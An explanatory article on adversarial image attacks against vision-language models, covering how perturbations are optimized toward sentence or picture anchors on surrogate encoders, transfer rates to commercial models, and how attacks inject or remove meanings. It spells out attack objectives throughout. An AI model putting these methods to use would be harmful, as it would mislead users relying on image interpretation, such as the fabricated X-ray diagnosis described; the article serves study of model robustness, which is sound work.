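# How adversarial attacks on vision-language models specify and measure a change of meaning

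## Shared image and text embeddings, and how small image changes exploit them

A vision-language model takes an image and a piece of text and produces more text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Researchers have known since about 2013 that small, computed changes to an image's pixels can make image-recognition neural networks fail, even when the image still looks ordinary. Vision-language models are also vulnerable to these adversarial images. Some attackers only want the model to be wrong, while others want a particular mistake, such as describing a dog in a photograph as a cat. To cause that mistake, an attacker has to express "cat", and often "dog" as well, in numbers, because the program that computes the pixel changes needs a quantity to increase or decrease. Those numbers usually come from an encoder, a neural network that turns an image or a text into a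 vector called its embedding.

### Contrastive training and cosine similarity

The best-known encoder of this sort is CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. Both produce vectors of length one with the same number of dimensions, so an image and a sentence become points on the same sphere, and the distance between them can be measured.

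For a batch of N image-text pairs, the program computes a similarity score for every image with every text, giving N × N scores, of which only N belong to real pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to raise those N scores and lower the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step also included about 1.07 billion false pairings. The loss measures how well the scores pick out, from the whole batch, the text that came with each image and the image that came with each text. The team had first tried the harder task of predicting a caption's exact words, but gave it up because the model learned too slowly.

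Training only pushes an image closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. It doesn't give any particular similarity score a fixed meaning or reserve a coordinate for a concept such as "cat".

The score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, the denominator is 1, so the cosine equals the dot product.

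Suppose, in two dimensions, that the caption "a dog" has the embedding (1, 0) and "a cat" has (0.6, 0.8). A photograph of a dog has the embedding (0.96, 0.28). Its cosine with "a dog" is 0.96, and with "a cat" it is 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.80. If someone alters the photograph so that its embedding moves to (0.8, 0.6), the cosine with "a dog" drops to 0.80, the cosine with "a cat" rises to 0.96, and "a cat" becomes the nearest caption. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) defines a CLIP-style classifier by this nearest-caption rule, in which the label is the caption whose embedding has the largest dot product with the image's embedding.

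Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and the cosines between images and sentences are much lower than in the toy example. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured them with one version of CLIP. Pictures that a text-to-image model had made from a sentence scored 0.313 with that sentence, while unrelated photographs scored 0.142. So a score of around 0.3 is a good match, even though the maximum is 1.

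### From the image encoder to the language model

CLIP doesn't generate text, so to get answers in words, developers connect an image encoder to a language model. The simplest well-known design is LLaVA, which combines CLIP's image encoder with the language model Vicuna (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). CLIP's encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors. LLaVA multiplies each vector by a trained matrix, the projector, to produce a "visual token", a vector of the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model processes the visual tokens together with the embeddings of the user's question and generates its answer one token at a time. Later versions replace the matrix with a small neural network but keep the parts in the same order (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026).

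Liu and colleagues first trained the projector alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the projector and the language model together. They never changed CLIP's weights, so LLaVA's image encoder is the same as the public CLIP encoder, and an attacker can run computations on it without running the rest of LLaVA.

An image encoder has more than one output. The common type, the vision transformer, cuts the image into small squares called patches. An image 224 pixels on a side, cut into 14-pixel squares, gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The network carries one vector for each patch and one extra vector that summarizes the whole image, and all of these exchange information from layer to layer. After a final projection, the summary vector becomes the pooled embedding, which CLIP's training compares with captions. The other 256 vectors are the patch embeddings. Each corresponds to a place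 in the image, although by the last layers it also carries information from elsewhere.

LLaVA's language model receives the grid of patch embeddings, not the pooled embedding. An attack on the pooled embedding therefore affects the language model only if it also changes the patch embeddings. It often does, since the same layers produce both. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) suspect that some attacks fail because they rely on this indirect effect. They tested LLaVA with three methods designed for image classifiers, which mainly disturb the pooled embedding. A judge model found that between 17.6% and 35.6% of the resulting captions, depending on the method, did not fit the original image. The figure was 55.4% for the team's own attack, which also disturbs the patch embeddings. That attack distributes the pixel changes differently too, so the comparison doesn't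 show which difference caused the higher rate.

### Adversarial images and the perturbation budget

Write x for the original image and δ for the change, so that the adversarial image is x + δ. Without a limit on δ the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could paste in a picture of a cat. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε, on the largest change to any single pixel value:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

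Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each colour channel. A budget of 16/255 allows each value to change by at most 16, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The budget is only a rough proxy for invisibility, because the same change can be invisible in fur but show up as a faint texture on a clear sky.

Results depend heavily on how much the attack may change each pixel. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a strong recent attack called PRAFAttack at two limits. Its success rate fell from 61.6% at 16/255 to 22.5% at 8/255. An altered image counted as a success if a language model rated the victim model's captions of that image and of the target picture at least 0.5 similar on a scale from 0 to 1.

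*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definitions of untargeted and targeted attacks on classifiers. Let f be the classifier, y the correct label of image x, and δ a change within the budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds if f(x + δ) = y\*, where y\* is a wrong label the attacker picked in advance. For a vision-language model, the original meaning (what the unaltered image shows) replaces y, and the target meaning (what the attacker wants the model to report) replaces y\*.

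Untargeted attacks can still produce specific errors. Zhang and colleagues altered 100 chest X-rays and asked GPT-4.1 for diagnoses. For one X-ray, the answer changed from "lung opacity" to "COVID-19", with high stated confidence and a paragraph of invented findings. The attack had only pushed the image away from its original meaning and did not target COVID-19.

### The basic objective

A targeted attack can optimize the image directly for a chosen answer. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) gives the usual formulation, in which the attacker writes a sentence and chooses the image change δ that maximizes the probability the complete model assigns to it. This requires the weights of the complete model, including its language model, and a lot of computing.

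Most of the attacks on meaning take a shorter route and work on the image encoder alone. With E for the encoder and r for a reference embedding that stands for the target meaning, the basic objective is

maximise cos(E(x + δ), r) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The anchor is the vector r, which may come from a sentence, a picture or both. Some papers, such as *SGHA-Attack* (2026), instead minimise the cosine distance, 1 − cos, which gives the same solution.

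Attackers use the gradient to find a good δ. An encoder is a long chain of smooth operations, so a program can work backwards from the cosine to the pixels and calculate whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the cosine, and how steeply. The program then shifts every value slightly in the direction that helps the attack, brings any that exceed the budget back within it, and repeats the process with the new image's gradient, often for hundreds of rounds. Each value changes only a little, but a colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, and the program chooses a direction for each one, so tiny effects that would normally cancel out add up.

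Zhao and colleagues lightly altered photographs unrelated to the target sentence and raised their cosine with it from the 0.142 mentioned above to 0.570, measured on the encoder that supplied the gradients. Pictures generated from the sentence itself reached only 0.313. CLIP therefore scored an altered photograph of something else as a much better match for the sentence than an illustration of it, so a high cosine with the anchor doesn't necessarily mean that the image shows what the sentence describes.

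### Surrogate encoders, victim models and transfer

Computing a gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's architecture and weights. Commercial models offer only black-box access, which lets users submit images and prompts and receive text. Attackers therefore compute the altered image on an open model, the surrogate encoder, and then submit it to the model they want to fool, the victim model. If the victim's answer changes as well, the attack has transferred. Some attacks also query the victim while computing the image. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) can use the victim's responses to guide the search, though all gradients still come from the surrogates.

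Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for an attack to transfer. The image change must affect the victim's image encoder, which may differ from the surrogate in design and training data. That effect must then persist through the projector and language model and alter the output text.

Their untargeted attacks on LLaVA show how much success depends on the first condition. The 55.4% success rate came from using a surrogate of the same CLIP type as LLaVA's encoder. The rate fell to 36.6% with a smaller CLIP model and to 34.2% with SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and captions. It was 19.6% with DINOv2, which was trained without text.

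The evidence for the second condition is less direct. The same team compared the 20% of image patches that mattered most to LLaVA's answers with the 20% that the type of CLIP encoder LLaVA uses weighted most heavily on its own. The overlap, measured as shared patches divided by all patches in either set, was 0.112, about the same as the 0.11 expected from two random selections of that size. The encoder's weighting was therefore almost no help in predicting which patches the language model relied on.

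The basic objective targets only the encoder's final embedding, which may not be the best target. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) compares the internal representations of two CLIP surrogates with those of two victims, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and finds that their similarity does not peak at the last layers.

Targeted attacks transfer less readily than untargeted ones. Liu and colleagues saw this in 2016 with five image classifiers, using pictures that all five originally classified correctly. After untargeted changes computed on one network, the other networks classified between 5% and 39% of the pictures correctly. (The pixel changes were large by current standards, about 23 steps out of 255 on average.) Targeted changes computed on one network almost never made another network give the target label. They succeeded more often when the team computed each image on several networks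 at once, presumably because a change that works on all of them depends less on the peculiarities of any one. *Chain of Attack* (2024) likewise reports that it is much easier to get an unrelated answer out of a large vision-language model than a chosen one.

Averaging over several surrogates has since become standard. With encoders E₁ to E_M, each with its own anchor rᵢ, the objective becomes

maximise (1/M) Σᵢ cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), rᵢ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

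Shahgir and colleagues state it in this form, taking the anchors from a target picture. Their strongest attack extends it: it uses five surrogate models and adds terms for patches and intermediate layers. This targeted attack transfers to current commercial models, at rates that vary considerably with the model and the pictures. By the same caption test as before, it succeeded on 36.8% of images against GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% against Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% against Claude Opus 5.5. On a second collection of photographs, the rates were 17.3%, 36.1% and 49.6%.

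All of these percentages depend on which vector is chosen as r and which outputs count as a change of meaning, and the mathematics doesn't determine either choice. Both were easy for the classifiers of 2016, because "cat" was an entry in a fixed list of labels and the attack had worked if the network returned that entry. A vision-language model has no such list. The attacker could take r from the word "cat", a longer sentence or a photograph of a particular cat on a sofa, and each gives a different vector. The victim model might answer "a cat", "a small furry animal" or "a dog lying next to a cat", and someone has to decide which of these answers count as success.

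## Target meanings set by a sentence, a picture or both

### Anchors, class labels and output strings

An anchor is a vector in an encoder's embedding space that represents a meaning, either in an attack's objective or in a measurement. An attacker gets an anchor for "cat" by running an example, such as the sentence "a cat" or a photograph of a cat, through the encoder and taking the output vector. The anchor depends on both the encoder and the example, so an attack that uses several surrogate encoders needs a separate anchor for each.

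A classifier labels an image "cat" when "cat" gets the highest score. The label therefore covers a region of images, and an attack on it succeeds once the image crosses the region's border. An anchor, by contrast, is a single point. An image's cosine similarity with the anchor rises gradually, and no particular value marks where the image starts to count as a cat.

If an attack aims at an exact output string, such as "a cat on a sofa", success is easy to check because any other wording, even "a kitten on a couch", counts as a failure. An attacker who uses an anchor doesn't choose the victim model's words and has to decide afterwards which wordings express the target.

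In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016), the anchor can be the features of a chosen picture or any other vector, including one that doesn't come from an example. An attacker can therefore average anchors or calculate new ones, but the simplest attacks use one picture or one sentence.

### Matching the features of a guide picture

Picture anchors are older than CLIP. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered one image until its internal features in a classifier matched those of another image, the guide. With φ for the features at a chosen layer, x for the original image and g for the guide, the objective is

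minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(g)‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The anchor is φ(g). The objective uses squared distance instead of cosine similarity, but the two are interchangeable for unit vectors because ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

The team tried this on 100 random pairs of photographs with a budget of 10/255, using a layer of 4,096 values near the end of the network Caffenet. Caffenet never gave an altered image its original label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's label, although the objective doesn't include labels. The match also extended beyond the label, since in a similar test 71% of the altered images had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as their guides. Images that the team altered only to get a wrong label didn't end up among ordinary images in this way.

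An attack can reach an anchor that doesn't mean anything. When the team gave Caffenet random weights, so that its features reflected no training, the attack still worked. With one kind of random weights, it cut the distance to the guide to 12% of its original value, the same as in the trained network. Whatever meaning an anchor has comes from the encoder's training, and it matters to the attacker only if the victim model treats similar vectors similarly, which it often doesn't. On average, 54% of the images altered for one network also fooled the others, but the other networks usually didn't give the guide's label.

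### Sentence and picture anchors in AttackVLM

CLIP made it possible to use a sentence as the anchor for an image, because its text and image encoders produce vectors in the same space. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues compared sentences and pictures as targets in an attack known as AttackVLM. For each photograph, they used a random caption c from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, as the target sentence.

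For the sentence anchor, they ran the caption through the text encoder T and solved

maximise E(x + δ) · T(c) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

For the picture anchor, they first gave the caption to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. With G(c) for the generated picture, the objective becomes

maximise E(x + δ) · E(G(c)) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attack needs no gradients from the picture generator, so a commercial one could also be used. The team used a generated picture instead of comparing images with the sentence directly because earlier research suggested that models like CLIP treat a sentence as a bag of words, which makes the similarity between a sentence and an image an unreliable measure.

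They then showed the altered images to six victim models and measured the cosine similarity between each answer and the target caption, averaged over the text encoders of five CLIP versions. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

| Victim model | Unaltered image | Sentence anchor | Picture anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
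| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |

The picture anchor did better on all six. But answers about unaltered photographs, which had nothing to do with the caption, already scored around 0.4, so only the rise above that level shows the attack's effect. For LLaVA the rise was at most 0.012, which is hardly an effect. BLIP and BLIP-2 have identical results for the sentence anchor, to three decimals, with all five text encoders. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison between anchors may be wrong for one of these two models.

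On the surrogate encoder the order was reversed. The sentence anchor reached the cosine of 0.570 reported in the previous section, while the picture anchor reached only 0.302, just below the generated picture's own 0.313. Zhao and colleagues attributed the sentence anchor's poor transfer to overfitting, meaning that the pixel changes exploited peculiarities of the surrogate that the victim models didn't share.

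They also refined the picture-anchor images by querying the victim model and changing each image to bring the text of the model's answer closer to the target caption. Scores rose to 0.542 for LLaVA and 0.846 for BLIP. Some of that gain may be less impressive than it looks, because the refinement optimizes much the same quantity that the evaluation measures.

AttackVLM is now mainly of historical interest. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* retested it with twice the budget, and it succeeded on between 0% and 4% of images against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attacks that use a target picture can still work, however. The paper's new attack also pulls the image towards a target picture, and its success rates on those models were 93%, 81% and 64% respectively, without querying them.

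### Does the modality gap explain the advantage of pictures?

Overfitting is one explanation for the sentence anchor's weakness. Another candidate is the modality gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, ran 5,000 captioned photographs through CLIP and found the images in one region of the sphere and the captions in a completely separate one. They define the gap as the difference between the two centres:

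Δ = (mean of the image embeddings) − (mean of the caption embeddings)

The gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings had a length of 0.82, on a sphere of radius 1. The embeddings of each type are crowded together. Two arbitrary captions had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 in the last layer of CLIP's text encoder, which probably explains why unrelated answers scored around 0.4 in AttackVLM's results.

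Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the start of training. An encoder with random weights already maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights produce different cones. Training then leaves the cones apart. The contrastive loss only compares scores within a batch, so if an image's scores with all the captions fall by the same amount, the part of the loss for matching that image to its caption doesn't change. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) instead attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, and reports that a gap remained even in a simulation without the suspected causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including insufficient training and biased training data. The gap itself isn't in dispute, and CLIP-style models still often have a pronounced one, according to *On the modality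 gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026).

It is easy to see how the gap could harm a sentence anchor. Suppose that the caption's embedding t is simply the embedding p of a matching picture, moved across the gap, so that t = p − Δ. Write v for the embedding of the altered image. The sentence objective is then

v · t = v · p − v · Δ

The term v · p rewards resemblance to the target. The term −v · Δ rewards moving out of the image region towards the captions, and it is the same for every caption, so it is not specific to cats. The victim's language model learned from embeddings of ordinary images and cannot make use of that movement. The cosine of 0.570 is consistent with this explanation, since it is far higher than the cosine between a sentence and a real illustration of it.

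*Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a different kind of system, which compares an image's embedding directly with text, for example to find pictures that match a search query. In these systems, sentence anchors performed well and picture anchors performed poorly. The better anchor seems to depend on what the victim does with the embedding, as one would expect if the two regions matter.

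But the gap can't be the whole explanation. The average squared distance between a picture and its caption equals the squared distance between the two centres plus a remainder that differs from pair to pair. A cosine of 0.313 corresponds to a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.313 = 1.37, and the gap contributes 0.82² = 0.67, about half. The other half would remain if the gap disappeared. This estimate is rough because the figures for the cosine and the gap come from different pictures. The gap also doesn't easily explain the results on UniDiffuser, where the sentence anchor achieved about 85% of the picture anchor's rise despite the same gap.

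AttackVLM's comparison also changed two things at once, because a generated picture avoids the gap by being an image but also has shapes, colours and a layout that the caption lacks. A fairer test would add Δ to the caption's embedding, rescale it to length one and repeat the attack. If the shifted caption did as well as the picture, the gap would be the main cause. Zhao and colleagues didn't try this, and a constant shift may not be the right correction anyway. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* notes that narrowing the gap after training may make a model perform worse, and Liang and colleagues found that widening it sometimes helps. The modality gap is probably part of the reason that pictures make better anchors for vision-language models, but AttackVLM's results don't show how much of the advantage it explains.

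### Anchors from sound and other media

Some encoders put more than images and text into one space. ImageBind and AudioCLIP also embed sound, and a picture of a dog lands near a recording of barking. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, used this to alter an image or a sound so that its embedding matched an input of a different kind. They minimise

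1 − cos(E_m(x + δ), E_n(y))

where E_m is the encoder for the input, E_n is the encoder for the other medium, and y is the target the attacker chose. A recording of a meow could serve as the anchor for a photograph of a dog. The encoder needn't have seen pictures paired with sounds in training, because an encoder that has learned to match both with text may also place related pictures and sounds close together.

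The victim system doesn't have to accept input in the anchor's medium either. An application that describes images aloud takes no text as input, but an attacker can still use a sentence to choose what it describes. In one demonstration, the team aligned a Magritte painting of an apple with the painter's remark "Everything we see hides another thing". Systems that generated text or pictures from the resulting embedding then produced output that reflected the remark instead of the apple.

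These attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time against classifiers built on ImageBind and AudioCLIP. Images computed on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, transferred to the same two encoders with success rates of 100% and 90%. Attacks on Titan, a commercial embedding model from Amazon, succeeded 42% of the time with the help of queries to the model. Zhang, Jha and colleagues found that they could always bring an altered input closer to its target than naturally related inputs are to each other, whichever two media they paired.

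The near-perfect rates call for caution because the classifiers pick the class whose embedding is closest to the image's, which is almost exactly what the attack optimizes, and no language model has to interpret the result.

Even in this favourable setting, a sentence anchor can be narrow. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues altered an image to match "A photo of an elephant". The image came first in a search for exactly those words but fell far down the ranking for "A walking elephant". In a classification test, a similar image failed when the class description changed to "A huge elephant". The attack was meant to target elephants in general but matched something closer to one particular sentence. To address this, the team uses several anchors at once.

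### "A cat" against one tabby on a sofa

Suppose an attacker wants a model to see a cat in a photograph of a dog, and can choose between the sentence "a cat" and one photograph of a tabby on a sofa. A toy embedding with three coordinates, for cat, stripes and sofa, makes the difference visible. (The toy ignores the modality gap.) Let the sentence be (1, 0, 0) and the photograph (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), which also has length one. The attacker might move the dog photograph's embedding to any of these places:

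| What the new embedding represents | Vector | Cosine with the sentence | Cosine with the photograph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain cat | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| An empty sofa | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| A striped cushion on a sofa | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A tabby on a sofa | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A striped cushion on a sofa matches the photograph better than a cat does. Nothing in the photograph's embedding marks the cat as the point of the picture, so the attacker has asked for stripes, a sofa, an indoor scene, a camera angle and the look of a photograph as well as a cat. The optimizer will raise the cosine through the sofa rather than the cat if that is easier.

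The sentence leaves out the sofa, but it also leaves nearly everything else open, including the breed, the number of cats, where they are, whether they are alive or drawn, and whether the dog is still in the picture. A victim model's output of "a black kitten in the grass" would match the sentence completely but the photograph only in part. The sentence's wording is also accidental content. "A cat", "a photo of a cat" and "my cat Felix" have different embeddings, and the elephant results suggest that such differences can determine whether the attack works.

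AttackVLM's generated pictures also contain details that the target sentence doesn't specify. A picture generator asked for "a cat" has to draw a particular cat in a particular place, so the generator chooses the breed and the background. Zhao and colleagues saw MiniGPT-4 add details that weren't in the target sentence, although a language model can also invent details that don't come from the generated picture.

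In the toy example, averaging the two cosines solves the worst problem, since the cushion drops to 0.40 while the plain cat and the tabby on the sofa tie at 0.80. This works because the sentence names only the thing in the photograph that the attacker cares about. If the attacker had used the full caption "a striped tabby lying on a sofa", its embedding would point in much the same direction as the photograph's, and the cushion would stay near the top.

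### Combining text and pictures

Recent attacks that use both kinds of anchor mostly take the longer caption. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, the attacker picks a target picture and has a language model write five descriptions of it, and five of the original image. With v for the altered image's embedding, p for the target picture, t for a description of that picture and s for a description of the original, the core of the objective is

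maximise cos(v, p) + α [cos(v, t) − cos(v, s)]

The number α sets the weight of the text. The full version averages these scores over several layers, encoders and crops of the image, and penalises uneven results. In each round it also joins the start of one description to the end of another, which varies the text anchor slightly and prevents the attack from fitting a single wording.

The attack succeeded on an average of 77.1% of images against ten commercial models, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier attack. On six of the models, removing the text lowered the average from 81.4% to 64.2%. But adding text to a simpler version, which used only the last layer and left out the random variation of the encoders, raised the average only from 59.8% to 60.7%, which could be chance. Text seems to help a lot only in combination with the other parts. The text term also both pulls the image towards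 the target's description and pushes it away from the original's. The comparison doesn't separate these two effects, so it can't show that the improvement came from describing the target in words.

Using both text and pictures as anchors does not guarantee success. In the same tests, Chain of Attack, which combines them on a single surrogate, succeeded on 0.6% of images on average. M-Attack-V2, the earlier attack that reached 65.5%, uses only pictures, on four surrogates. The choice of surrogates and how an attack uses them appear to matter more than whether the anchor includes text.

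*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* gives a definition of the target that covers all of these cases. The target meaning, y, comes from a target picture, a written description or both. With f for the victim model and q for the user's question, the attack succeeds if

f(x + δ, q) ∼ y

where the symbol ∼ means that the answer semantically agrees with the target: it describes the content of y and not that of the original image. This definition contains no vector. It treats the anchor as a means of producing a certain kind of answer, and an attack that reached its anchor without changing the answer would count as a failure.

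In practice, the same work uses a narrower version. Its loss takes anchors only from the target picture, both from the whole image and from its patches. To test for success, a language model again compares the victim's captions of the altered image and the target picture, but the pass mark is 0.3 instead of 0.5. In the tabby example, the sofa therefore affects both the computation of the altered image and the comparison of captions. The definition also requires the original content to be gone, but neither the loss nor the pass mark checks this separately, so a caption such as "A dog lying next to a tabby on a sofa" could well pass.

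## Original meanings, and why removing one differs from adding another

A victim model that answers "A dog lying next to a tabby on a sofa" reports the target meaning but still reports the original one too. An attack achieves injection when the target appears in the model's answers, removal when the original no longer does, and complete replacement when both happen. Most of the objectives described so far contain only an anchor for the target, so it isn't obvious why they should remove the original.

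### Ways to specify the original meaning

An attacker who wants to push an image away from its original meaning also needs an anchor for that meaning. The simplest is the clean image's own embedding, E(x), which takes no extra work to obtain. Like a target picture, though, it includes everything in the photograph, so moving away from the lawn behind a dog also counts as progress. The unaltered image also has the highest possible similarity with itself, and the gradient at a maximum is zero, so the program has no direction to follow. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, start instead from a copy of the image with a tiny amount of random noise, which is enough to make the gradient nonzero.

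A caption is more selective, but it has the same drawbacks as a sentence used for the target. Some attacks use both. The Grounding-Driven Attack of Zhang and colleagues has separate terms for the clean image and for its caption, while *Chain of Attack* mixes the two into a single anchor:

F = α E(x) + (1 − α) T(c)

Here c is a caption that another model wrote for the clean image, T is the text encoder and α sets the share of the image.

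Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, use several captions of the same image. Their attack, SADCA, first changes the image within the usual budget to

maximise Σₘ cos(E(x + δ), T(cₘ))

where c₁ to c_M are the captions. For vectors of length one, this sum is M times the dot product of the image's embedding with the average caption embedding. If every caption mentions a dog and only one mentions its red collar, the average points mainly towards the dog. Li and colleagues treat the resulting picture as the "semantic centre" of the original. It is an odd sort of centre, because it is itself an adversarial image. SADCA also changes a word in the caption, and it uses the centre to push the altered caption away from the picture. It pushes the altered image away from the captions directly.

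The attacker can also leave the original unspecified, as AttackVLM does, and hope that the pull of the target is enough.

### Push and pull in Chain of Attack

Chain of Attack has anchors for both meanings. It builds the target anchor in the same way as F, from a target sentence and a picture generated from it. In each round, a captioning model also describes the current altered image, and the attack mixes that caption's embedding with the image's. Write s_t for the cosine between this mixture and the target anchor, and s_o for its cosine with the original anchor. The attack maximises

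L = max(|s_t − β s_o| + γ, 0)

The term s_t pulls towards the target, and −β s_o pushes away from the original. The weight β is between 0 and 1, which makes the push weaker than the pull.

The last term, γ, is a margin. In an ordinary margin loss, it sets how far one similarity must lead the other before the difference stops affecting the loss. Here, a positive γ has no effect on the gradient, because the absolute value can't be negative, so the cut-off at zero never applies and γ only adds a constant. The absolute value also lets the program increase L by moving away from the target while s_t is smaller than β s_o. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix fixes this by leaving the absolute value out, but the cut-off then removes the gradient when s_t is below β s_o by more than γ, so starting too far from the target would stall the attack. In both versions, any gradient comes from the difference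 s_t − β s_o.

That difference has a simple geometric meaning. With v for the embedding of the altered image, r for the target anchor and s for the original anchor,

v · r − β v · s = v · (r − β s)

Pushing and pulling is therefore the same as pulling towards one new anchor, r − βs, which is the target with part of the original subtracted. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, "a dog" was (1, 0) and "a cat" was (0.6, 0.8). With β = 0.5, the new anchor is (0.1, 0.8), or (0.12, 0.99) after scaling to length one. An embedding at that point has a cosine of 0.12 with the dog, compared with 0.6 for an embedding at the cat, but its cosine with the cat is 0.87 instead of 1. Dogs and cats both have fur and four legs, so subtracting the dog also removes some of what makes the image a cat.

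On UniDiffuser, which is easy to attack, adding the push-pull objective to the rest of Chain of Attack raised the targeted score from 91.7% to 94.2%. The share of answers unrelated to the original rose only from 98.7% to 98.9%, but it was already close to 100%.

The targeted score needs care, because it isn't simply the share of answers that match the target. A language model gives each answer 1 point if it matches the target, half a point if it matches neither meaning and nothing if it matches the original, and the score is the average. Against LLaVA-7B, the score was 14.5%, and 28.4% of the answers had lost the original meaning. If t is the percentage that matched the target, then

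t + ½ (28.4 − t) = 14.5

which gives t = 0.6. By the paper's own formula, then, nearly all of the successes against LLaVA were removals. The same calculation for UniDiffuser gives 89.5%.

### Removal without a destination

An attack that injects a meaning has a target to move the image toward, but an attack that removes one doesn't. Using "a picture without a dog" as the anchor doesn't solve this, because CLIP handles negation badly. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) give the example of a search for "not a yellow coat" that returns yellow coats. They also prove, for a simplified world of separate objects, that no embedding space like CLIP's can correctly represent both basic image content and negation.

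The lack of a destination makes removal easier, since any other meaning will do. Zini and colleagues tested both tasks with the same encoders and budgets. They took 1,000 photographs, paired each with a random target picture, and either pulled the embedding towards the target's or pushed it away from the original's. A language model then compared one-sentence descriptions. These are the success rates at the smallest budget, about 13/255:

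| Victim model | Pull: description matches the target | Push: description no longer matches the original |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.2% | 93.7% |
| Granite-Vision | 41.2% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 93.0% |

Quadrupling the budget raised the rate for the pull to 25.0% on Qwen2.5-VL, but the rate stayed at about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. The attack used each victim's own image encoder, so poor transfer can't explain the low rates. The judge checked the descriptions produced under the pull only against the target, so the comparison doesn't show how often the pull removed the original without adding the target.

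Removing the original meaning and adding a new one also differ in how well they survive later changes to the image. When *Chain of Attack* added random noise to its altered images, UniDiffuser's captions drifted back towards the original meaning, and some captions along the way combined both meanings. The photograph's visible content still supports the original meaning, while the target meaning depends entirely on the small changes made by the attack. *SGHA-Attack* tested Chain of Attack against defences such as image compression and found that it still fooled the victim models at comparable rates but produced the target meaning much less often.

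Easy as removal is, a plain push can be wasteful. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PA-Attack*, observed that it concentrates on a few patches and may change only some attributes of the picture. Their remedy is to give the image somewhere to go. They run a few thousand photographs through the encoder, sort the results into clusters and average each cluster, patch by patch, into a prototype. For each image, they choose the prototype least similar to it. With Eⱼ for the embedding of patch j and pⱼ for the same position in the prototype, the attack in effect aims to

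maximise Σⱼ wⱼ [cos(Eⱼ(x + δ), pⱼ) − cos(Eⱼ(x + δ), Eⱼ(x))]

The weights wⱼ are larger for the patches that the encoder's summary vector draws on most. This push-pull objective has no target meaning, because a prototype averages many different photographs and needn't depict anything, and nobody checks whether the victim's answers resemble it. Success is measured by the drop in the victim's performance. At a budget of 4/255, the score for how well LLaVA's captions agree with human ones fell from 115.5 to 4.1.

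Mei and colleagues found that, on three collections of images, the push alone cut the victim's scores by an average of 78%, and adding the prototype raised that to about 81%. In the full attack, pulling towards the farthest prototype gave 82.9%, the average of the photographs gave 81.8%, and the single most similar photograph gave only 61.4%. So it hardly matters what the attack pulls towards, as long as it isn't close to the original.

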